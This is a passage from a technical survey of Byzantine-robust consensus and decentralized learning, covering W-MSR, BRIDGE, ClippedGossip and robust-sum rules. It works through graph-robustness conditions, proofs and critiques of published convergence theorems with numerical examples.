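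The condition is necessary. If the honest subgraph is not (F+1)-robust, it contains two groups in which no node has more than F honest neighbours outside its own group. Suppose one group starts with the lowest value in the network and the other with the highest, and the Byzantine nodes send each group its own value. Every node in the low group then receives at most F larger values and discards them all. Nodes in the high group likewise discard all smaller values, so the two groups never agree.

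The condition is also sufficient. The highest honest value never rises and the lowest never falls, so each approaches a limit. Suppose the two limits differ. Let the upper group be the honest nodes close to the upper limit, and the lower group those close to the lower limit. Because the honest subgraph is (F+1)-robust, some node in one of the groups has at least F + 1 honest neighbours outside its group. If the node is in the upper group, these neighbours all hold clearly lower values. It can discard only F of them, so at least one remains and lowers the node's value enough to take it out of the group. Repeating this step empties one of the groups in finitely many rounds, which contradicts that group's limit.

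This argument gives no useful estimate of how fast W-MSR converges. The gap it has to control involves α^N, where α is the smallest weight and N is the number of honest nodes. With α = 1/7 and N = 99, α^N is about 10^−84, a worst-case figure that doesn't predict how long W-MSR really takes. For plain gossip, the spectral gap does give a rate.

The exact condition is also hard to apply because nobody knows in advance which nodes are honest. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore give a sufficient condition on the whole graph. If the graph is (2F+1)-robust and no honest node has more than F Byzantine neighbours, W-MSR succeeds wherever the Byzantine nodes are. Deleting the Byzantine nodes removes at most F neighbours from each honest node, so the remaining honest subgraph is at least (F+1)-robust.

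A 2F-robust graph does not always guarantee consensus. LeBlanc and colleagues give a counterexample with ten nodes for F = 1. Two of the nodes, x1 and x2, each receive values from a different pair of nodes, and one node in each pair is bad. The bad node in the first pair always sends x1's own starting value, and the honest one sends something larger. x1 discards this one larger value and never moves. x2 is stuck in the same way at a higher value, so the two never agree. A third neighbour for each would have helped, because each would then have had two honest neighbours and could have discarded only one of their values.

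A malicious node must send the same value to all its neighbours, so it cannot mislead different groups with different values. With at most F malicious nodes in the whole network, W-MSR succeeds if and only if the graph is (F+1, F+1)-robust. A graph is (r, s)-robust if, for any two disjoint non-empty groups of nodes, either every node in one of the groups has at least r neighbours outside that group, or at least s nodes in the two groups combined have at least r neighbours outside their own group. In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) checked the necessary and sufficient conditions for W-MSR in Coq, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

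Applying the three conditions to a complete graph of 100 nodes shows how much the fault model matters:

| Bad nodes | What W-MSR needs | Kind of condition | Most bad nodes among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most F Byzantine neighbours per honest node | Honest subgraph is (F+1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient | 33 |
| At most F Byzantine neighbours per honest node | Whole graph is (2F+1)-robust | Sufficient | 24 |
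| At most F malicious nodes in total | Whole graph is (F+1, F+1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient | 49 |

The exact Byzantine condition gives the familiar limit of one third, which is 33 nodes here. The condition on the whole graph allows only 24, but it can be checked without knowing which nodes are Byzantine.

W-MSR still succeeds on a changing network if the graph is robust enough at least once in every c rounds, for some fixed c. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a 14-node network in which the node with the most neighbours was malicious, and deleted about half the links at random in nine rounds out of ten. The honest nodes still agreed under W-MSR, though more slowly, whereas under plain averaging the malicious node pulled them outside the range of their starting values.

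### Agreement on which value?

W-MSR guarantees that the honest nodes converge to a common value within the range of their initial values, but that value may be far from their initial average. In the 14-node simulation, the malicious node could have set the final value to anything between 0 and 1 by holding that value throughout.

Even without an attacker, trimming can erase an honest node's contribution. Suppose four honest nodes, all linked to one another, hold 0, 0, 0 and 4, and run W-MSR with F = 1 and equal weights. The three nodes at 0 discard the 4 and stay at 0. The fourth node discards one 0 and averages 4, 0 and 0 to get 4/3, then moves to 4/9 in the next round and continues towards 0. The nodes converge to 0, although the average of their starting values is 1. The mean squared distance from that average falls from 3 to 1, which is better than no communication. But the fourth node's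 value has no effect on the final result, because W-MSR trims extreme values whether they come from an attacker or from an honest node with unusual data.

### Random graphs and the cost of robustness

Zhang and colleagues studied how common robust graphs are. In an Erdős–Rényi random graph, every pair of n nodes has a link with the same probability p, independently of the others. It was already known that as n grows, such graphs become r-connected around

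p = (ln n + (r−1) ln ln n) / n

and that this is also where every node comes to have at least r neighbours. Zhang and colleagues proved that r-robustness appears at the same density. Just above it, the probability that some group containing up to half the nodes fails to be r-reachable tends to zero. Two disjoint groups cannot both contain more than half the nodes, so at least one of them is r-reachable. The matched cliques are thus an exception that random linking almost never produces in a large network.

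W-MSR can handle one Byzantine neighbour per node if the graph is 3-robust. For n = 1,000 and r = 3, the formula gives p ≈ 0.0108, or about 10.8 neighbours per node on average. Connectivity alone requires about 6.9, so the added robustness requires fewer than four more neighbours per node.

These figures come from a limit as n goes to infinity and are optimistic at n = 1,000. With p = 0.0108, a graph of 1,000 nodes has on average about 1.4 nodes with fewer than three neighbours, and a single such node rules out 3-robustness. Roughly three in four graphs at the threshold would fail for this reason alone. Raising the average degree to 15 reduces the expected number of such nodes to about 0.04, although a graph without them may still not be 3-robust.

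Connectivity is a less reliable guide to robustness in networks whose links depend on distance. Zhang and colleagues proved that r-connectivity and r-robustness coincide for nodes on a line that are linked when they are within a distance ρ of each other, provided the nodes span more than 3ρ. The result fails in two dimensions, where two tight clusters of sensors form the matched cliques if each sensor can reach only its counterpart in the other cluster.

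### Testing a graph

To show that a particular graph is not r-robust, it is enough to find one pair of groups that both fail to be r-reachable. There is no known way to confirm that a graph is r-robust without checking every pair, and a graph of 100 nodes has more than 10^47 pairs. Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a graph is r-robust is coNP-complete for every r ≥ 2, so no algorithm can do it efficiently on all graphs unless P = NP.

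For each pair of groups, take the largest number of neighbours that any node in either group has outside its own group. The smallest of these numbers over all pairs determines how robust the graph is. Zhang and colleagues also showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always approximate that smallest number to within a factor of less than two.

Even a network that an engineer can analyse may be too sparse for these guarantees. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) points out that r-robustness gives no guarantee for W-MSR on graphs where every node has three neighbours. In a simulation on such a graph with two malicious nodes, W-MSR did worse than the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, under which each node keeps giving some weight to its starting value. This rule does not reach the exact average, but its error bound holds whether or not the graph is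 robust.

### Building robust graphs

Building a robust graph is much easier than testing whether a graph is robust. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that an r-robust graph stays r-robust when a new node is added with links to any r existing nodes. If the new node is a group by itself, it has r outside neighbours. If it is part of a larger group, the guarantee for the old graph still applies to the rest of that group.

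The preferential-attachment model, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, grows networks in this way. For r = 3, one can start with a 3-robust graph of five nodes and nine links, then add 995 nodes with three links each. The resulting 1,000-node graph has an average degree of about 6, roughly half of what a random graph needs to be 3-robust. However, the links may be concentrated on a few hubs, so a single Byzantine hub could affect many nodes.

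A widened ring, in which each node has links to nodes at fixed distances around the ring, avoids hubs. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) studies graphs of this type. If 100 nodes each have links to the three nearest nodes on either side, the graph is 3-robust. W-MSR with F = 1 then tolerates 14 Byzantine nodes if they are at least seven places apart, but loses its guarantee if two of them are close enough to share an honest neighbour. A graph is always at least μ2/2-robust, but a robust graph can still have a small μ2, which is only 0.055 for this ring.

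The minimum number of links is known only for certain cases. Lee and Panagou (2024), in *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs*, proved that every r-robust graph has at least 3r(r−1)/2 links, however many nodes it has. They also built graphs that reach this bound with 2r − 1 nodes, the smallest number that allows r-robustness. In these graphs, r − 1 hubs are linked to every other node, and the remaining r nodes form a tree. For r = 3, this gives the nine-link graph above, with two hubs and three nodes in a line.

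Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, extended the work to (r, s)-robust graphs. With 300 nodes, the sparsest graph that reaches the maximum of 150-robustness has 33,601 links, a quarter fewer than the complete graph's 44,850, but its average degree is still 224. They left the sparsest graphs for lower levels of robustness, which matter more for sparse networks, to future work.

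Lee and Panagou simulated W-MSR on the sparsest 5-robust graphs with nine and ten nodes, two of them Byzantine. The honest nodes reached agreement on these graphs, but failed to agree after Lee and Panagou removed a single link from each.

Relaying values can also reduce the number of links needed. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, adapted W-MSR to nodes that receive values from several hops away, and showed that the network can then be less well connected than ordinary W-MSR requires. The matched cliques suggest why, since with two hops each node can receive values from the other clique through its 49 clique-mates as well as from its own partner. Relayed values take longer to arrive, so Yuan and Ishii also analysed the algorithm with delays. Relaying also adds traffic and loses some of the simplicity that made W-MSR attractive.

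### ByRDiE and BRIDGE

W-MSR averages one number per node, while a machine-learning model has many parameters and changes as it trains. Two methods, ByRDiE and BRIDGE, extend trimming to this setting. ByRDiE, the older one, updates one coordinate of the model at a time, and each node trims the values it receives for that coordinate before averaging them. Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, argue that this approach suits deep neural networks poorly because calculating the gradient for a single coordinate takes significant computation.

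BRIDGE updates all the coordinates in the same round. Let b here be the largest number of Byzantine nodes in the whole network. For each coordinate k, node j discards the b largest and the b smallest values that it received. It then averages the rest with its own value and takes a gradient step:

[w_j(t+1)]_k = average of the remaining values of coordinate k − ρ(t) [∇f_j(w_j(t))]_k

The step size ρ(t) shrinks roughly as 1/t. Unlike W-MSR, BRIDGE always discards b values at each end, even when the node's own value is more extreme, so each node needs more than 2b neighbours for any of their values to remain. The trimming may keep some coordinates of a neighbour's model and discard others.

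BRIDGE treats each coordinate separately, so the number of nodes it needs does not grow with the size of the model. For the same reason, the resulting vector can lie outside the convex hull of the honest models, as with the coordinate-wise median.

Yang and Bajwa state the requirement on the graph in a different form from LeBlanc and colleagues. Delete all the Byzantine nodes, then delete up to b further incoming links at each honest node. Whichever links are deleted, there must remain a group of at least b + 1 nodes from which information can reach every honest node. This amounts to requiring that the honest subgraph be (b+1)-robust:

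- If it is (b+1)-robust, deleting b incoming links per node leaves it 1-robust, and LeBlanc and colleagues proved that some node then has a path to all the others. The group of such nodes cannot have b members or fewer, because then neither it nor the remaining honest nodes would be (b+1)-reachable.
- If it is not (b+1)-robust, there are two groups whose members each have at most b outside neighbours. Deleting those links cuts off both groups, so no node can reach everyone.

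Yang and Bajwa describe checking their condition efficiently as an open problem. The condition is equivalent to robustness, so the coNP-completeness result means an efficient check for general graphs is unlikely to exist. Yang and Bajwa generated their test networks at random and observed that the condition often holds when every node has more than 2b neighbours.

Their proof that the nodes agree uses the fact that any Byzantine value that survives trimming lies between two honest values. If a Byzantine value survives, at most b − 1 other Byzantine values can be among the b discarded at either end, so at least one discarded value at each end is honest. The surviving value can therefore be rewritten as a weighted average of two honest values, which turns the whole update into an average over honest nodes plus a gradient step. Because the gradient steps shrink, the disagreement they introduce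 dies out.

Under the theorem, the honest models also converge to the minimiser of the expected loss, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of examples per node grows. This result requires a strong assumption about the data, that all nodes draw their training examples independently from the same distribution. It also requires the loss to be bounded and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as a fixed parabola, with a gradient that does not change too abruptly.

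When the honest nodes' data come from the same distribution, it is harmless that trimming does not give the average of their values. With enough data, every honest node's loss has nearly the same minimiser, so it matters little which honest values the trimming removes. But with that much data, a node training alone would also find that minimiser, so the convergence result does not by itself show that communication helps. If the distributions differ, the minimisers differ too, and trimming can discard an honest node's contribution, just as W-MSR discarded the 4 among three 0s.

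## Proofs for clipped gossip

Clipping avoids the stalemate that W-MSR reaches on the matched cliques, because a node limits how far an outlying value can pull it instead of discarding the value. A node at 0 with a partner at 1 moves slightly towards 1 in every round, as long as the clipping threshold is above zero. He et al. use clipping in their algorithm, ClippedGossip. They prove a convergence rate and a bound on how far attackers can shift the honest average, neither of which the W-MSR proofs give in a useful form.

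### One update with a small and a large radius

In each round, an honest node i subtracts its own model from each neighbour's, shortens any difference longer than a clipping radius τ_i, and adds the weighted results to its model:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + Σ_j W_ij clip(x_j(t) − x_i(t), τ_i)

where clip(z, τ) = z × min(1, τ/‖z‖). A difference shorter than τ passes unchanged, and a longer one keeps its direction but has length τ. Unlike BRIDGE, which sorts each coordinate separately, ClippedGossip treats the model as a single vector. A Byzantine neighbour j can therefore move node i by at most W_ij τ_i per round, whatever it sends.

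Suppose a node holds 0, its two honest neighbours hold 1 and 5, and its one Byzantine neighbour sends 1,000 or −1,000. All four nodes have three neighbours, so every Metropolis weight is 1/4. If the Byzantine neighbour had no effect, the node would move to (1 + 5)/4 = 1.5. The spectral gap γ measures the speed of this ideal round.

| Radius τ | Attacker sends −1,000 | Attacker sends 1,000 | Largest distance from 1.5 |
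|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1.375 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| 50 | −11 | 14 | 12.5 |

With τ = 0.5, the attacker can move the node by only 0.125, but the honest neighbours together move it by only 0.25 instead of 1.5, so information spreads slowly. With τ = 50, clipping leaves the honest values unchanged, but the attacker can add or subtract 12.5. Any radius between 1 and 5 gives the smallest worst-case error here, 1.25, because lowering the radius within this range reduces the attacker's influence and the contribution of the neighbour at 5 by equal amounts.

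### Theorem I

Let x̄(t) be the average of the honest models before the round, and ρ² their average squared distance from it. Theorem I of He and colleagues states that, with an appropriate radius at each node and some constant c,

average of ‖x_i(t+1) − x̄(t)‖² ≤ (1 − γ + c√δ_max)² ρ²

‖x̄(t+1) − x̄(t)‖² ≤ c² δ_max ρ²

where the average runs over the honest nodes, and both left-hand sides are expectations if the models are random. The first line bounds the distance from the old average, so it includes both the remaining disagreement and any shift that the attackers cause. In it, 1 − γ is the contraction of an ideal round and c√δ_max is the damage from clipping and attacks. The second line bounds the shift in the honest average, called the drift.

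The damage term comes from a trade-off like the one in the table. For node i, let S_i be the sum of W_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² over its honest neighbours.

1. Clipping an honest difference of length a removes a − τ if a is larger than τ, which is never more than a²/τ. The total loss of honest information is therefore at most S_i/τ.
2. The Byzantine neighbours move the node by at most δ_i τ.
3. The sum S_i/τ + δ_i τ is smallest when τ = √(S_i/δ_i), and it then equals 2√(δ_i S_i).
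4. Honest nodes that are close to their average are also close to one another, so the average of S_i is at most a fixed multiple of ρ².

The proof gives a squared error of at most 32 δ_max ρ², so c = √32, or about 5.7. In the example, S_i is 6.5. The radius from step 3 is √26, or about 5.1, which is almost the best choice in the table.

Without attackers, δ_max is zero, the radius is infinite and the theorem's bound is that of plain gossip, with no drift. If γ = 1, as on a complete graph, one ideal round would bring every node to the average, and the bound on the remaining squared error is c² δ_max ρ². He and colleagues point out that this matches the form of the best guarantees with a trusted server. However, the bound improves on the starting error only if δ_max is below 1/32, far from the limit of one third.

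In the third case the honest nodes already agree, so ρ = 0 and both bounds are zero. Attackers cannot break the agreement because the theorem's radius shrinks to zero along with the disagreement. With a fixed positive radius, they could keep pushing the nodes by up to δ_i τ in every round. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives a related proof that clipped gossip with any non-zero threshold is not "majority-dominant", meaning a majority of identical inputs does not always decide the output.

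Over many rounds, the drift adds up. The distance between nodes and their average shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − γ + c√δ_max each time, so the drifts form a geometric series whose sum is at most

ρ × c√δ_max / (γ − c√δ_max)

If c√δ_max equals γ/2, the nodes may agree on a point as far from the true average as their average distance from it at the start. Guaranteeing a long-run improvement therefore requires c√δ_max < γ/2, a stricter condition than the one for a single round.

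### How much Byzantine weight the theorem covers

One round is certain to reduce the error only if 1 − γ + c√δ_max < 1. This means c√δ_max < γ, and with c² = 32,

δ_max < γ²/32

The limit falls with the square of the spectral gap, so halving γ cuts the permitted Byzantine weight to a quarter.

He and colleagues conclude that clipped gossip provably ensures robustness on a reasonably well-connected network, for which they suggest γ = 0.35, with a mild share of attackers, such as δ = 10%. The constant in their own proof, c = 5.7, does not support this example. With that constant, the limit on δ for γ = 0.35 is 0.38%, and 10% is 26 times as much. At δ = 10%, the bound on the squared error after one round is (0.65 + 1.79)² ρ², almost six times its starting value. The example would satisfy Theorem I only if c were below 1.11. No impossibility result rules the example out, since with equal link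 weights the condition 2b < μ2 holds whenever 2δ_max < γ, and 0.2 is less than 0.35.

A network with a bottleneck does much worse. He and colleagues give a spectral gap γ of 0.0154 for two cliques of ten honest nodes joined by a single link, which limits the Byzantine weight to about 1/135,000. If a node in one of the cliques gains a Byzantine neighbour, Metropolis weights give that neighbour about 1/11, roughly 12,000 times the limit. A second link between the cliques, placed at random, raises γ to 0.0286 and increases the limit by a factor of 3.4, which is still far too low.

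With Metropolis weights, a Byzantine node that reports a low degree receives a weight of 1/(d + 1) from a victim with d neighbours. Since γ is at most 1, Theorem I requires this weight to be below 1/32, so d must be at least 32. The theorem therefore doesn't cover attacks on a node with fewer than 32 neighbours, however well connected the graph is. He et al. note that their constants can be tightened. For averaging alone, a sharper inequality in step 4 gives c = 4 and lowers the minimum to 16. He et al. also suggest that honest nodes can reduce δ_max by giving more weight to themselves. But if every node halves the weight of all its links, γ generally halves along with δ_max, so δ_max/γ² doubles.

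He and colleagues present their criterion as applying to a much broader range of graphs than the conditions for trimming, which they state in terms of the total number of Byzantine nodes. The exact condition for W-MSR instead assumes that each honest node has at most b Byzantine neighbours. Under that assumption, any network with equal link weights that satisfies δ_max < γ²/32 has μ2 above 32b, so its honest subgraph is at least 16b-robust. W-MSR needs the subgraph to be only (b+1)-robust, so it also reaches agreement on every such network that Theorem I covers. Theorem I adds the rate and the bound on the distance from the average.

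### Nodes with a Byzantine majority

He and colleagues also write that their guarantees hold even if most neighbours of some honest nodes are Byzantine. Their condition on δ_max contradicts this, because if Byzantine neighbours receive more than half of a node's total weight, their share is far above 1/32.

A node whose neighbours are mostly Byzantine would not benefit from reducing all their weights. In a network of n honest nodes, γ is at most n/(n−1) times the total weight that any honest node gives to its honest neighbours, and so at most twice that weight. If the Byzantine neighbours have at least as much weight as the honest ones, δ_max is at least γ/2, which is always more than the γ²/32 that the condition allows. Such a node can therefore satisfy the condition only if it gives its Byzantine neighbours much smaller weights than its honest ones, and it has no way to tell them apart.

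The supporting experiment used a ring of five honest nodes, one of them with three Byzantine neighbours and two honest ones. With Metropolis weights, δ_max is 0.5 and the limit is about 0.002. Clipping defended this network in simulated training, but that is not evidence about the theorem. For networks above the limit, He et al. conjecture more cautiously that honest nodes may still agree within each well-connected part that the attackers have not cut off. They leave the proof to future work.

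### Does the limit have to be quadratic?

According to He and colleagues, the condition cannot be improved, because their example of two cliques with a Byzantine node shows that poor connectivity can greatly amplify an attack. With cliques of 50, however, the Byzantine weight in that example is at least 24 times γ, and tens of thousands of times γ². The example proves that clipping must fail in some cases, but it is equally consistent with a limit proportional to γ.

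The square comes from step 4 of the proof, which treats neighbours as if they might disagree as much as nodes at opposite ends of the network. On a graph with a bottleneck, neighbours mostly hold nearly the same value in the slowest pattern of disagreement. For that pattern, the average of S_i is at most 2γρ², which is much smaller than 4ρ² when γ is small. Steps 1 to 3 then give a damage term of √(8 δ_max γ), and the condition becomes δ_max < γ/8.

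This calculation covers only one pattern, but Gaucher and colleagues later proved a general result of the same kind in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*. Their condition is linear in the Byzantine weight b and the algebraic connectivity μ2, and their framework includes ClippedGossip as a special case. The quadratic limit is therefore a weakness of the first proof, not a limit on what clipping can tolerate.

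### A radius that depends on who is honest

The main objection to Theorem I concerns the radius, which the proof sets to

τ_i = √(S_i/δ_i)

S_i is a sum over honest neighbours only, and δ_i is the weight of the Byzantine ones. Gaucher and colleagues call this an oracle rule, since a node would have to know which of its neighbours are honest, and could then ignore the others instead of clipping. During training, the node would also need to know how noisy its neighbours' gradients are. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* makes the same objection and adds that the theory does not cover the radius that He and colleagues recommend in practice.

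That practical radius is adaptive. A node ranks the models by their distance from its own and takes the closest ones, up to a total weight of 1 − δ_max. It then sets τ_i to the square root of the weighted sum of their squared distances. The node needs only an upper limit on the Byzantine weight. In the earlier example, if the node counts its own model among the closest, it selects the neighbours at 1 and 5 and gets a radius of √6.5, or about 2.5.

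The adaptive radius is at most √δ_i times the theoretical one, because its formula omits the division by δ_i. That factor is a half in the example and a tenth if δ_i is 1%, though He and colleagues describe the adaptive radius as generally a bit smaller than the theoretical one. Attackers can shrink the adaptive radius further. If the Byzantine neighbour in the example sends 0, the node's own value, it displaces the neighbour at 5 from the closest group. The radius drops to 0.5 and the node moves by 0.25 instead of 1.5.

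On the matched cliques, the adaptive radius can bring back the stalemate that clipping was meant to avoid. Suppose again that one clique holds 0 and the other holds 1, and that each node allows for two Byzantine neighbours, so δ_max = 2/51. Each node's closest models are those of its own clique, which are identical to its own, so the radius is zero and no node ever moves.

A large radius avoids this problem but gives the attackers more influence. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) describes an apparent circularity in which the radius needed to let honest messages through depends on how much the honest nodes disagree, which in turn depends on the radius. The paper resolves this with an explicit limit on the Byzantine weight. When the weight is below that limit, any large enough radius leaves every honest message unclipped, on an event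 that the proof specifies. The proof compares the real system with a virtual one that clips only Byzantine messages and shows that the two behave identically.

### Clipping as gradient descent on the links

In *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (preprint 2024; *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Gaucher and colleagues interpret clipping through the dual of the training problem. The original (primal) problem is to minimise the sum of the honest nodes' losses, subject to each pair of neighbours holding the same model. The dual replaces each constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a variable on the corresponding link. Gradient descent on the dual changes the multiplier on the link between i and j in proportion to x_j − x_i, the difference between their models.

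When the task is to average starting values, the multiplier is the total amount that has passed along the link. Suppose two nodes hold 0 and 4 and the step size is 1/4. The first round transfers 1, leaving the nodes at 1 and 3, and the second transfers 0.5. Over all rounds, the transfers add up to 2, which brings both nodes to the average. Clipping the difference at τ = 2 limits each transfer to 0.5, so agreement takes longer, but the total is still 2. Gaucher and colleagues proved that ClippedGossip with one radius for the whole network is exactly gradient descent on the dual with the gradient clipped separately on each link.

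This interpretation makes the attackers' influence easy to bound. With one global radius τ, honest neighbours move each other by equal and opposite amounts, so only links to Byzantine nodes can shift the honest average. Each such link can change the sum of the honest values by at most the step size times τ per round. The bound on the total shift is therefore proportional to the sum of the radii over all rounds, which suggests shrinking the radius and eventually stopping the gossip.

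Gaucher and colleagues derived a global clipping rule of this type, under which the squared distance from the original average never increases, but the nodes may never agree. Suppose one honest node holds 1, all the others hold 0, and the Byzantine nodes also send 0. If there are more Byzantine links than links to the node holding 1, a safe global rule must clip every link between nodes with different values to zero, so no node's value changes. The rule also needs coordination across the network and works poorly on sparse graphs. On a modified torus with 16 honest nodes, each with two Byzantine neighbours, it allows no communication.

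If each node sets its own radius, neighbours no longer move by equal amounts. In the two-node example, radii of 1 for the node at 0 and 2 for the node at 4 move the nodes to 0.25 and 3.5, so the average falls from 2 to 1.875 even without an attacker. But the honest nodes can reach agreement, and each can compute its radius from what it receives. Gaucher and colleagues proposed that a node with N_b Byzantine neighbours lower its radius until it clips exactly 2N_b neighbours. At least N_b of these are honest and at least as far away as the radius, so the attackers together cannot pull harder than honest neighbours would without clipping. In the example with neighbours at 1, 5 and 1,000, the rule gives a radius of 5, which is one of the best choices. The rule also works with an upper limit on N_b instead of its exact value.

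Their theorem guarantees agreement if, with unit weights,

N_b ≤ μ2² / (4 μmax)

at every honest node, with μ2 and μmax taken from the honest subgraph. On a complete graph this allows one fifth of the nodes to be Byzantine, compared with about 3% under Theorem I, and the radius no longer depends on who is honest. The condition is still quadratic, though, and on the 10 by 10 torus the right-hand side is less than 0.005, so the theorem does not cover even one Byzantine neighbour.

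The dual approach is also harder to use beyond averaging, because for a general loss each node must solve a small optimisation problem to recover its model from the multipliers. Gaucher and colleagues prove convergence only for averaging and discuss general losses as a possible extension.

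## How many Byzantine neighbours clipping can tolerate

Clipping exactly 2N_b neighbours works on far more networks than its first analysis showed. That analysis required b, the number of Byzantine neighbours per node, to be at most μ2²/(4μmax). In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher and colleagues proved that one round of the same rule brings the honest nodes closer to their initial average whenever 4b < μ2. On a complete graph the two conditions agree, and both allow up to one fifth of the nodes to be Byzantine. On sparser graphs the new condition can allow more. For example, if two cliques of 50 honest nodes are connected so that every node has eight neighbours in the other clique, μ2²/(4μmax) is 0.97, so the old condition allows no Byzantine neighbours, while the new one allows three per node.

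The new proof covers trimming as well as clipping, and describes the quality of each rule with a single number, ρ.

### Summing differences instead of averaging models

In each round, an honest node i applies a rule F to the differences between its neighbours' models and its own, and then takes a step of size η:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + η F(the differences x_j(t) − x_i(t), with weights w_ij)

If F is the plain weighted sum, this is ordinary gossip. Gaucher and colleagues look for rules whose output stays close to the sum over the honest neighbours, whatever the Byzantine ones send.

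In many earlier methods, each node instead applies a rule designed for a server, such as a median, to the models it receives. The result is at best an average over the node's own neighbourhood, which gives well-connected nodes too much influence. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) showed that this distorts training even if the attackers have no effect. In its example, node n has the loss ½‖x − z_n‖², and every node computes the exact average of its own and its honest neighbours' models. The nodes should settle on the average of the z_n, but on an incomplete network they generally settle on a weighted average. With the hub at 0 and its three outer nodes at 4, equal weighting again gives 2.4 instead of 3, because the hub's loss makes up 40% of the total weight instead of 25%. If all the z_n were equal, the weights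 would not matter, which is why robust averaging can work when every node's data come from the same distribution.

This bias disappears because nodes sum the differences between their neighbours' models and their own without dividing by the number of neighbours. If the hub holds 0 and the three outer nodes hold 4, the hub moves up by 12η and each outer node moves down by 4η, so the average stays at 3. If every node divided by its number of neighbours, the hub would move up by only 4η and the average would fall by 2η. Subtracting the node's own model does not remove the bias by itself, because the median of the differences plus the node's model is the median of the models.

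### Robust sums

Suppose F receives vectors z_1, …, z_n with weights ω_1, …, ω_n. F is a (b, ρ)-robust sum if, for every set S that leaves out inputs of total weight at most b,

‖F − Σ_S ω_i z_i‖² ≤ ρ b Σ_S ω_i ‖z_i‖²

S is the set of honest neighbours. The node does not know which neighbours are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every possible S. If all the honest neighbours have the same model as the node, the right-hand side is zero and the attackers cannot move the node's model.

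A smaller ρ is better. A node with h honest neighbours that ignores all its neighbours (F = 0) has ρ = h/b, and a useful rule must have a smaller ρ than this. Some well-known rules have not been proved to do so. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) lists proven error coefficients for server rules. For a node with 50 neighbours, one of them Byzantine, these convert to ρ of about 6.9 for the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and about 204 for the geometric median, compared with 49 for ignoring all neighbours.

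The geometric median does so badly because its error does not shrink as the Byzantine weight does. If more than half of its inputs are identical, it returns their shared value whatever the others are, so it can reach the same kind of stalemate as W-MSR. In an example from Wu and colleagues, six honest nodes form two groups of three, and each node has two neighbours in each group. If each group agrees on a different value, three of the five values a node compares (its own and its four neighbours') are identical, so no node ever changes its value.

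### One round of robust gossip

Let V be the honest nodes' average squared distance from their mean x̄, and take μ2 and μmax from the honest subgraph. The main theorem of Gaucher and colleagues assumes that F is a (b, ρ)-robust sum, that 2ρb ≤ μ2 and that η ≤ 1/μmax. One round then gives

average of ‖x_i(t+1) − x̄(t)‖² ≤ (1 − η(μ2 − 2ρb)) V

‖x̄(t+1) − x̄(t)‖² ≤ 2ρbη V

The first line shows that the algorithm reduces the error whenever 2ρb < μ2. The second limits how far the attackers can move the honest average. Suppose 100 honest nodes and 10 Byzantine ones form a complete graph and use a rule with ρ = 2. With η = 1/100, one round leaves at most 40% of the squared error. With 24 Byzantine nodes the bound is 96%, and with 25 it no longer guarantees any improvement.

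The proof treats robust gossip as plain gossip with a disturbance, and amounts to five steps:

1. Let e_i be the difference between F's output at node i and the true sum over its honest neighbours. The update is then plain gossip among the honest nodes plus ηe_i. By the definition of a robust sum, ‖e_i‖² is at most ρb times the weighted sum of squared differences between node i and its honest neighbours.
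2. Add this up over all honest nodes. Each honest link counts twice, so the total squared disturbance is at most 2ρbQ, where Q is the weighted sum of squared differences over all honest links.
3. Split the disagreement into the eigenvectors of the honest Laplacian. If a pattern with eigenvalue μ has size a and the disturbance adds e to it, its new size is a − η(μa − e). This equals (1 − ημ)a + ημ(e/μ), a weighted average of a and e/μ, so its square is at most (1 − ημ)a² + ηe²/μ.
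4. Add up the patterns. The sum of μa² is Q, and every μ is at least μ2, so the total squared distance from the old average falls by at least ηQ(1 − 2ρb/μ2). The same bound covers the shift in the average itself, because η is at most 1/μ2.
5. Q is at least μ2 times the total squared distance, which gives the first line of the theorem.

In this proof, the progress from gossip and the damage from attackers are both multiples of Q. Both are therefore small on a graph with a bottleneck, which is why this condition is linear, while the one for ClippedGossip is quadratic.

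### Clipping, trimming and their values of ρ

Gaucher and colleagues named their clipping rule CS+, for clipped sum. With unit weights, a node sets its clipping radius to the length of the 2b-th longest difference, shortens any longer difference to that length and adds up all the differences. Their second practical rule, the geometric trimmed sum, discards the b longest differences and adds up the rest. On a complete graph with equal weights, this second rule is the same as Nearest Neighbor Averaging (NNA), an earlier method in which each node averages the models closest to its own.

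Suppose a node holds 0, its honest neighbours hold 1 and 5, and it has one Byzantine neighbour. The honest sum is 6. If the Byzantine neighbour sends −1,000, the trimmed sum discards that value and gives 6, while CS+ clips it to −5 and gives 1. But if it sends −4.9, the trimmed sum discards the honest 5 and keeps the −4.9, which gives −3.9, an error of 9.9. The error of CS+ here is at most 5, whatever the Byzantine neighbour sends.

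This example also shows why ρ is 2 for CS+. Clipping an honest difference of length a removes a − τ, where τ is the radius, and the Byzantine neighbours contribute at most bτ. At least b of the 2b neighbours at or above the radius are honest, so subtracting τ for each of them cancels the bτ. The remaining error is at most the total length of the honest differences among those 2b neighbours, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the squared error is at most 2b times the sum of their squared lengths. The trimmed sum discards at most b honest differences, but the Byzantine values it keeps can be as long as the discarded honest ones. This can double the error and quadruple its square, so ρ = 4.

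| Rule | Does the node need to know who is honest? | ρ | One round must help if | Byzantine share allowed on a complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
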